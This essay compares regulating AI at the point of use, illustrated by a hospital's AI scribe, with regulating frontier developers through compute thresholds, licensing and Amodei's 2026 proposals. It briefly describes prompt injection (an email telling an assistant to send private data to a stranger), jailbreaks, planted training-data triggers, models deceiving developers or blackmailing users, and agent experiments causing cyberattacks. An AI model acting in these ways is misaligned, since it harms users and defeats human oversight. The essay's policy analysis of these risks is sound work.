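# Regulating AI where it is adopted or where it is developed

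## Where in the chain from training to daily use AI can be regulated

AI regulation consists of the laws, official standards and court rulings that govern how companies build artificial intelligence and how people and organisations use it. The field is growing fast. State lawmakers in the United States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Journalists tend to group such laws together. They called both Colorado's 2024 act on biased automated decisions and California's 2025 act on catastrophic risks landmark AI legislation, although Colorado's act deals with matters such as hiring and lending and California's with a handful of companies that train very powerful models.

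A government can regulate AI where companies develop the most capable models, or where hospitals, banks, employers and software firms use them. It can also do both, as the European Union does in its AI Act. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sets out how the Act divides duties. The disagreement is over where the heavier duties belong.

A general-purpose model is an AI program that can do many kinds of task, such as drafting letters, writing code or summarising a conversation. It gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of numerical settings, called parameters, using a vast quantity of text and other data. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many companies and people are involved between a model's training and the point where its output helps or harms someone, and a rule can apply to any of them.

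### A hospital buys a note-writing assistant

One example of AI adoption is a hospital buying an AI scribe. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of a rollout at the Cleveland Clinic, describes how the product works. With the patient's consent, the scribe records the consultation, and a language model turns the recording into a draft note in the electronic patient record. The clinician then reviews, edits and signs the note.

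*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of US hospitals in a 2025 national survey used generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text or images, up from 32% a year earlier. The survey also found that 73% used AI to document visits. A single hospital's decision to buy AI is adoption, while the rise from 32% to 77% is an example of diffusion, the spread of a technology through society.

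Few hospitals train such a model themselves. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from an outside firm other than the supplier of their record system. These firms are often integrators, which build products on another company's model. For example, OpenAI (2026) names Abridge and Ambience as companies that build clinical documentation tools on its API, the interface their software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models.

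The chain starts with the suppliers of computing power. Nvidia has 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Most developers rent their chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These cloud companies meter every customer's use for billing and can cut a customer off at once. They can see how much computation a customer buys but very little about its purpose. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore call rules at this point blunt, because a limit on chips holds back medical research as much as weapons work.

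The developer, the company that trains the model, chooses the design, training data and built-in safeguards, and decides which tests to run before release. It also knows how much computation the training took. While the integrator uses the model through an API, the developer can change the model, refuse service and, in principle, watch for misuse, within its contracts' limits on access to patient data. It loses those powers if it releases the model as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained parameters. The developer cannot make sure that a clinician reads the draft in either case.

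Further along the chain, the integrator picks the model, writes its standing instructions, designs the note templates and decides whether the screen has a button for suggested diagnoses. It can test the finished product and collect error reports from many hospitals, but it relies on the developer's documentation to know what went into the model.

The scribe connects to the patient records through a plugin, which is software that lets a model read data or take actions. The integrator, the supplier of the record system or a third firm may make the plugin. Whoever makes it decides which records the model can read, and whether the model can only propose an entry or can also file one and order a blood test.

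The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the product. It decides which staff use the scribe, in which consultations, after what training, and whether anyone may file a note without reading it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells hospitals to prepare a safety case and a data protection assessment before use, and afterwards to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. According to the guidance, a hospital cannot control the privacy policies that apply when the model runs on a supplier's computers, and the data protection assessment is hard to carry out because the hospital can see little of how the product works.

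Only the clinician can see both the patient and the draft, so the clinician's signature is a valuable check, and much depends on it. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners in August 2025, found 141 AI scribe users among 1,003 respondents. Of those users, 32% said they encountered errors often or always, and 14% said they encountered errors with significant to critical implications. These figures reflect the doctors' own impressions and include only errors that somebody noticed.

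The patient can decline the recording if someone asks, and 63% of the doctors who used scribes routinely sought consent. The patient has almost no other control and sees less than anyone else in the chain, but suffers if the note is wrong.

One company can hold several of these positions. Google rents out computing power, trains models and sells finished applications. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore advise lawmakers to regulate by the function a company performs in the chain, whatever else the company does.

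### Three kinds of trigger

Every rule needs a trigger, a fact that determines whether it applies. For AI, the trigger can be the system's purpose, the model's properties, or the type of company that developed the model.

Use-based regulation starts from a product's purpose, and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, takes this approach to AI scribes. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to check is not a medical device. The same software becomes one if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis. A scribe is also a medical device if it works out which follow-up tests a patient needs and orders them without a clinician's approval. All three products could use the same language model. Device status matters because an outside body must certify all medical devices except those in the lowest risk class.

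Whether clinical software counts as a medical device depends on interpretation as well as on technology. According to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), NHS England's guidance of April 2025 held that summarising would probably make an AI scribe a medical device, but the MHRA's examples of July 2026 suggest that it would not. US law also sorts clinical software by its intended function, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) by the law firm Cooley, though another firm, Frier Levitt, notes that the latest federal guidance does not directly address documentation assistants. Australia's regulator, the TGA, treats a scribe as a medical device once an update gives it a therapeutic use.

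Use-based regulation can place duties on the manufacturer rather than the user. The MHRA's rules do this, and in this example the manufacturer is the integrator. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*, the EU's medical device regulation gives hospitals no duties, whereas its AI Act requires them to assign competent, trained staff to oversee the AI in a device.

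Model-based regulation starts from a property of the model, most often the amount of computation used to train it. A compute threshold is an amount above which a model falls under a rule. A standard approximation gives the figure:

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The factor of six comes from training, in which the computer performs, for each token, roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change. Suppose the model behind the scribe has 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training then took about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but below California's threshold of 10^26, so the developer has extra duties in Europe that it does not have in California.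 A model with the same number of parameters would cross California's threshold at about 42 trillion tokens.

The calculation doesn't include the hospital's purpose, and the integrator's work barely changes the result. If the integrator trained the model further on a billion tokens of clinical notes, it would add about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or roughly one part in 15,000. The duties fall on the developer, whatever the model is used for.

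According to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lawmakers chose training computation because it tracks capability fairly well, is simple to measure and exempts smaller developers, whose training runs cost far less. It has become a less reliable guide to capability as developers have found ways to improve models with computation used after the main training run.

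Entity-based regulation applies to the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes it as the main approach for frontier AI and suggests, as an example, covering any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. If the scribe's developer spends that much, the rule covers it even when the integrator has picked one of its small, cheap models that no compute threshold would cover. The rule doesn't cover the hospital, or the integrator unless it also spends that much.

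An entity-based rule can also cover conduct that doesn't involve a product. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples include a developer that poorly protects a dangerous algorithmic secret, or fails to vet staff who could sabotage its safety systems. Another is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model before, or without, releasing it. No integrator, hospital or patient is involved at that stage, so rules on medical devices don't apply, and neither does a model-based rule that takes effect only on release. A use-based rule could still cover some internal uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan concede for a developer that sets its model to trade on financial markets.

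The condition that triggers a law can differ from what the law regulates. For example, a law might apply to any developer that has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, and then regulate that developer's security and management as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this combination as a sensible intermediate step.

### Before harm and after it

Rules also differ in when they apply. Suppose a patient asks whether her chest pain could be heart disease, and the AI scribe records heart disease as a diagnosis. NHS England lists mistaking a hypothetical remark for a confirmed finding among the known hazards. The clinician, running late, signs the note, and another doctor prescribes treatment based on it.

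Several rules could have applied before that point. A government might license developers or require them to test a model before release. Something close to this may already be happening in practice in the United States. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. Closer to the patient, a regulator can require certification of the scribe, and a health service can require an impact assessment from the hospital. England's clinical safety standards for suppliers apply to all digital products in the health service, including scribes that device law does not cover.

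After the harm, the patient can sue, and regulators can enforce existing law on negligence, data protection or misleading advertising. This requires no special AI statute, but someone has to work out who was at fault. NHS England calls liability complex and largely uncharted. It warns that if no one can establish which party is liable, or if the supplier lacks sufficient insurance, the claim may fall back on the hospital, which cannot delegate its duty of care. A hospital can reduce that exposure by contract, and this is one way liability changes what companies do before any harm occurs.

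Curl and Rozenshtein describe the benefits and drawbacks of regulating before harm occurs and after it. Preventive rules suit harm that is irreversible or happens too fast for courts to help. But they require lawmakers to predict the harm, which is hard for a technology with so many uses, and they burden harmless products along with dangerous ones. Responsive rules let a society learn from what goes wrong, but only after people have been harmed, and those victims may be too poor to sue or may each have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

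Any of the three triggers can be combined with either timing. A compute threshold can trigger a duty to test before release or to report incidents afterwards. A rule about hospital software can require certification or leave the hospital open to legal claims.

### The limit on enforcement

A legislature could write duties for every party in the chain, but it could not enforce them all equally well. An enforcer needs legal authority, money and people who understand the technology. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that a rule without enforcement can be worse than no rule, because it burdens honest parties and gives everyone else an illusion of oversight.

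Far fewer organizations develop frontier AI than deploy AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, while the hospital survey alone went to 6,175 institutions, and hospitals are only one kind of deployer. A small expert agency could get to know ten companies well if it could recruit people able to judge their work, but such people are scarce in government. Many deployers already answer to a regulator that knows their field. Medical device agencies, financial supervisors and employment authorities already have staff, testing procedures and legal powers.

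Regulators have limited capacity, and an inspector who is studying a developer's training run cannot at the same time check how hospitals use AI scribes. At which points in the chain from training to daily use should the main duties fall?

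## The case for regulating how AI is used

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), makes a widely discussed case for putting the main duties near the point of use. They call AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are. Such technologies transform an economy, but people can still keep control of them without drastic new policies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that they expect profound effects, many of them unpredictable, after some readers took "normal" to mean that AI would change little. Their example was chatbots harming some users' mental health, which surprised most observers.

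### Four stages between a model and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies innovate by building products with it. Adoption and diffusion follow as hospitals buy AI scribes and change their routines to suit them. A better language model can help patients only after a company has built it into a scribe and a clinician has started using it.

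Progress at one stage doesn't remove the delay at the next. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on public roads can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, though others think the adoption figures show that it is spreading unusually fast.

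According to the guide, "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." If so, many people who have no control over the model can still influence the result. A hospital can restrict who uses the scribe, a medical device regulator can refuse to certify it, and a court can award damages. Because these limits lie outside the software, a model that improved its own design would still need a clinician's signature on a prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think governments can worry less about how fast capabilities grow and should concentrate on deployment.

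One of their examples is a tool that Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to detect a diagnosis that somebody had already made. The failure appeared only in use, which is consistent with the argument. But Epic chose the inputs and could have prevented the error more easily than any hospital, so the place where harm appears is a poor guide to who should have the duty to prevent it.

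Events in the summer of 2026 challenge the claim about deployment more directly. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, describe badly designed experiments at AI companies that led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved. A defender of use-based regulation could reply that a developer who gives an agent internet access is already using it and should be held responsible like any other deployer. That reply preserves the principle of regulating use, but it also extends regulation to what developers do inside their own labs.

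### The same request can be harmless or criminal

Whether a capability does harm often depends on facts that the model doesn't have. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password. The attacker collects personal details from social media, picks a target, asks a model for a persuasive message and uses the stolen password. A marketing department might ask for much the same message, and the crime is evident only in the attacker's own software, which links the steps together.

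A developer who trains the model to refuse such requests will therefore block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. The developer could give the model more information about each user, such as a search history, but that would put private data at risk and violate the security principle that a program should have access only to what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen email filters, browsers and staff training, which also work against human attackers. They accept that training models to refuse harmful requests reduces offensive outputs and hinders casual wrongdoers, but they object to relying on it as the main defence.

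Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), similarly argued that the creator of a model cannot guarantee that it will be used harmlessly, just as the maker of a web browser or a calculator cannot. He added that if the law made creators liable anyway, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build general-purpose tools.

Tests before release are also limited because a regulator who certifies an agent today can't examine how it will behave with a tool invented next year, according to a proposal in Fortune (2026).

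The argument from context is weaker when the purpose of a request is clear from its content. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for complete instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, and a developer can refuse such requests with little harm to anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker still needs materials and equipment to make a biological weapon, and that governments can control those whether or not the attacker used AI.

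### Regulators who already know the field

Most high-risk industries already have safety rules that apply with or without AI. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine and now governs how AI tools handle patient data. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that halt trading, and did not need to regulate how trading algorithms were developed.

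Narayanan and Kapoor also cite self-driving cars. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, which they think is a large part of why it fell behind. Regulators could tell which company's car had crashed, and they could revoke its licence. Regulation has worked less well for social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause, companies have faced less pressure to fix them, and regulators have acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so their case for sector regulators is stronger in some sectors than in others.

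They also criticise some use-based rules. A law that labels all of insurance or hiring as high-risk treats a program that rejects claims the same as one that converts scanned forms into text. They argue that risk varies more between tasks within an industry than between industries. Britain's approach to AI scribes avoids this mistake because it depends on what the software does with the consultation.

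### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the economy but disagrees about safety. Thompson argues that AI develops dangerous abilities its own makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, including bans on releasing some products. The two authors answered in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they set out three marks by which to recognise an extraordinary intervention:

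- It is precautionary. The government restricts an activity because of harm it anticipates, without evidence that the harm has occurred. The mark is more pronounced if a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model falls on the developer and its honest customers, while the criminal is someone else.
- It bypasses normal government. The executive acts alone, for example by emergency declaration, and avoids the procedures that hold it to account.

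The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. The essay places voluntary pre-release testing low on the scale and calls chip export controls modest. Licences for each new model, or a ban on open-weight models, would rank much higher. If the advocacy group ARI is right that the Trump administration has been stopping releases on unspecified criteria, that practice has all three marks.

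The second mark assumes that a developer only supplies a tool and somebody else misuses it. That isn't true of the attacks MacCarthy and Beier describe, which the developers' own experiments caused. A rule on how companies test unreleased agents would restrict the party responsible. Because those attacks have already happened, the rule would not be based only on anticipated harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject, and they count estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe among those grounds. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' figures differ by orders of magnitude. The same uncertainty affects their own position, as they partly acknowledge, because nobody can calculate the harm from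 failing to act either.

### Licensing and free speech

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish a model might also violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts there are especially suspicious of prior restraints, such as requirements to get official permission before publishing.

The closest precedent is the regulation of encryption. According to the 2026 essay, the federal government imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules for encryption source code were a prior restraint, but the court withdrew the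 opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that what the code can do matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it.

These cases do not settle the matter for AI, because programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, whereas hardly anyone can interpret a model's parameters. The objection is strongest against a ban on publishing research or training code, and less certain for open-weight models. It is weak against a rule on how a developer guards a model it does not intend to publish.

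### Three programmes with one slogan

People who want to regulate AI use rather than AI development support at least three different programmes, which would lead to very different laws.

The most limited approach is to enforce existing laws. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault (2025) argues that fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not the offender uses AI, just as murder is illegal whatever the weapon. Perault adds that lawmakers do not write special rules for making hammers and did not burden the protocols that carry web pages and email. Perault would fund technical training for prosecutors and accept new laws only where evidence of a risk shows that the benefits exceed the costs. Chisholm takes a similar position in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, written for the Foundation for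 Economic Education, a free-market group.

Perault mainly worries that start-ups can't afford the lawyers they would need to comply with rules on models. Perault's firm manages funds that invest in technology companies, so it has a financial interest in keeping those companies' costs down. The worry is reasonable for a rule that covers every developer, but a rule that applies only above a high compute threshold exempts most start-ups. The hammer comparison also leaves out products such as aircraft and medicines, whose manufacture governments do regulate.

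Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to relying on old laws at all. They argue that a government builds up regulatory debt when it stretches laws written for other industries to cover new technology. They compare this to technical debt in programming, where quick fixes make each later change to a program harder. They want Congress to rebuild the regulatory system and create a new expert agency.

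A second programme would create new duties for deployers and for the companies that provide AI services. The *IEEE Spectrum* article "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use" (February 2026) takes this approach, as does the proposal in *Fortune*, which compares AI with driving and medicine, which governments regulate because of their consequences. Regulators would require continuous evaluation in actual use instead of certifying a system once.

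*The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experience. Dhar and Sedoc spent several years at New York University building DBOT, a group of AI agents that value companies' shares the way a well-known finance professor does. They consider it practically impossible to firmly guarantee that the technology itself will behave well, and they call for legislation on its use and monitoring by companies. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) goes further and recommends regulating everything that creates risk in a given use, not just the AI. For an AI scribe, that could include whether the hospital gives clinicians enough time to read the drafts.

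Under a16z's approach, the hospital would answer under ordinary negligence law if a false note injured a patient. The other programme could require it to test the scribe beforehand, keep records and report errors, even if nobody was harmed. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* argues that use-based rules sound market-friendly but often have a far broader scope. A law on AI in hiring can cover every employer that buys the software, and compliance costs are now a main complaint against such laws.

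Narayanan and Kapoor favour a third programme, public investment in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. In their 2026 essay, they propose using AI to search for security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts who report them. They also recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. This programme doesn't depend on identifying a wrongdoer, and taxpayers fund much of it. How well it works compared with nonproliferation is disputed.

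Resilience as they define it also includes some duties for developers. Their 2025 essay supports transparency requirements, reporting of harmful incidents and whistleblower protection, arguing that these help whether or not AI turns out to be normal. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe resilience as the most neglected defence and say it must become central, with work on the models' own behaviour as one part of a larger set of defences. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers cannot do the work alone. This position is even easier to combine with frontier rules.

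### Attackers can skip the slow stages

A hospital may need years to buy a new product, train its staff and change its routines, but a criminal needs only access to a capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the 2026 essay that an attacker can cause harm without going through this slow process of organisational adoption. The four stages explain why AI may change employment gradually, but they do not protect against deliberate misuse.

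On misuse, the two authors rely instead on the balance between attack and defence. Programs that find security flaws automatically have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited because they knew their own systems better and could fix the flaws they found. In their view, language models continue a change that computer security has already coped with.

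The essay admits that the change was painful. In the early years of the internet, teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. It predicts that AI will put schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at real risk, and concedes that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. The slow diffusion it describes makes the problem worse, because organisations such as hospitals take time to test and install each repair, and attackers can strike before they finish.

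They also concede that resilience requires a lot from government. Legislators must provide money, agencies cooperate, and thousands of local bodies act on warnings. The essay describes the US federal government as bad at this kind of work, which helps explain why an order to a few AI companies looks attractive.

### A forecast that people can check

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple software. They argued that enormous amounts of calculation help in chess, but that political events involve so much chance that skilled people are already close to the best possible accuracy. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution had never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there was no reason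 to think they were near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that human intelligence is special because people have mastered tools, including AI, not because of their biology.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score in each round. Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

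| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in the latest round is not statistically significant. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Individual rankings still slightly favour people. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

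Other results suggest that AI systems and skilled human forecasters are roughly equal. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans in July. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AI systems took the top two places in September, the first time one had won (AFP, "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future", October 2026). Winning a large contest depends partly on luck, so the comparison between teams is the better test.

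The prediction has held so far, because roughly matching the professionals does not make the bots meaningfully superior. But the professionals' lead fell from 20 points in the spring of 2025 to almost nothing a year later, and it would be unwise to base a policy on the two staying level. Because the prediction has no deadline, no single result can confirm it, though a clear win for the bots would refute it.

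Only part of the policy argument depends on whether the forecast is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor use the forecast to support a broader claim, that AI will not become much more capable than people who work with AI, so people can control it by ordinary means such as audits, access limits and automatic shut-offs. Bots that clearly beat expert teams would weaken that claim, but they would not affect the phishing example, the point about sector regulators' expertise or the free speech objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject the one about safety.

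Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, would threaten more of the argument. The guide acknowledges that its whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be if this happens. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity of that kind occurs. Self-improvement would begin at a developer, before any hospital, bank or employer had the new model.

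## The case for regulating frontier developers

Several dangers, including self-improving AI, could arise at a developer before anyone else has the model. People who want the main duties to fall on frontier developers now give these dangers great weight, although their original argument dealt mostly with what happens after release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made that argument four months after OpenAI introduced GPT-4. The paper's 24 contributors worked at universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not all endorse every claim in it.

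"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, causing catastrophic damage through cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. The paper did not treat the models of 2023 as having such abilities yet. The definition uses the word "could" so that developers would take precautions before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous.

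### Three premises from 2023

The argument has three premises: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to contain them once a model is in use, and these abilities spread quickly to other people.

As developers add computation and data, a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly, but particular skills can improve suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues give unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples, though they acknowledge that some researchers doubt these jumps are real. Users also find abilities that the developer missed. For instance, they discovered that a model solves more problems when prompted to reason step by step. Supporters of use-based rules cite such surprises as a reason not to rely on tests before release, but Anderljung and colleagues conclude that developers should test before release and again whenever they learn something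 important about what the model can do.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but some users find wordings that get around the training. Attackers can also hide instructions in material the model reads, such as an email that tells an AI assistant to send its owner's private data to a stranger. The 2023 paper agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the harm in a request may depend almost entirely on context the developer can't see. But unlike them, it concludes that if safeguards will sometimes fail, the developer has to decide before release whether the model is safe enough to release, and on what terms.

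Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within about a week people had posted them on public websites. A team at Stanford then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. In two other cases, a different group matched a leading model, once after seven months and once after two years. The paper that presents these examples warns that they are not necessarily typical, and an imitation of ChatGPT need not be as capable as the original. If capabilities spread this fast, controls on release may also delay their spread only briefly.

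Anderljung and colleagues argued that rules for hospitals or banks leave a gap, because a regulator can inspect a hospital but has no similar power over a criminal or a hostile government. They therefore proposed safety standards for developers, duties to register and report, and a means of enforcement. Enforcement could come from an authority with power to punish violations, or from licences for releasing frontier models and possibly for training them. They wanted these rules in addition to rules on other AI risks. They also listed practices that needed more work, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations, which was proposed as legislation in 2026.

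### Before any customer has the model

A thief can steal a model before its developer releases it, as the 2023 paper points out. Whoever copies the parameters can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and the developer can't cut off access. A use-based law does little to address theft, because nobody is using the model when the thief copies it.

Internal deployment can create a danger that testing each model separately would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a very capable agent whose training included no dangerous secrets about biology, and the other is much weaker but was trained on unpublished data about making biological threats. Each might seem acceptable alone, so an inspector would have to look at the company's activities as a whole to see what the two could do together.

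The use of AI in AI research makes internal deployment riskier. If a company uses a model with a hidden flaw to train new models, update old ones or monitor its security, the flaw can affect all of this work. The developer also avoids the delays that slow a hospital's purchase, because it is using its own model.

Some people who generally prefer use-based rules accept part of the case for regulating developers. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) starts from existing law applied sector by sector, but considers security during training the least controversial of the frontier proposals and supports duties to monitor agents inside the lab and report serious incidents. Limits on self-improvement seem harder to enforce, because a law would have to define self-improvement. Engineers already use coding agents to improve the software that trains models, and an agent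 may also run experiments and select the best results. Lorica doubts that a ban would mean much unless lawmakers said which of these activities it covered.

### Flaws that a hospital's tests would miss

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of a model's most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, form during training, and that users will generally be unable to detect them. An attacker could also plant text in the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. If the model behind an AI scribe has a flaw that shows up in one consultation in a million, a hospital that checks 10,000 draft notes has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A law that makes users responsible for an AI system's conduct also achieves little if the system defrauds or blackmails those users.

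This argument shows more clearly what deployers can't do than what developers can. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to establish during training. Some experiments suggest that a model might deceive its developer to avoid losing its original goals, but researchers disagree about whether the results predict behaviour in ordinary use. Some faults also appear only in use, as when Epic's sepsis tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but failed in hospitals. However, the developer can repair a model for every customer at once, while a hospital that finds a fault can only complain, work around it or stop using the product.

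Supervision also seems easier when there are few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, at this scale, government assessors could work faster than a private assessment industry that does not yet exist. The institute was commenting on a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The test would therefore constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to complete it on time.

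Private firms could make up for the shortage of experts in government, but Lorica warns against copying credit rating agencies. Before the financial crisis, these agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities while taking fees from the banks that sold them. Lorica thinks Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail, is a better model.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

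By 2026 the heads of several frontier companies were asking for regulation. In June, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for compulsory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must also improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

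Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into five principles for legislation at the end of November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- A developer would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or put a new one to work internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
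- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
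- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. It also reports that on the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

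Amodei's plan covers more than testing before release, because the duties begin with training and internal use. The power to block a model would be an extraordinary intervention by Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, since it acts on anticipated harm. Amodei wants a defined administrative procedure to keep such decisions from being arbitrary or secret. Amodei opposes a general pause, which the November essay calls infeasible and undesirable because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. The plan would accompany strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

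The case for a law rather than voluntary restraint is that one careless company can endanger everyone even if all the others behave well. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research that would improve later models, and it postponed its next training run from November to January to work on security and alignment. The voluntary wait is far shorter than the one Amodei would impose on everybody, which fits the argument, because a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

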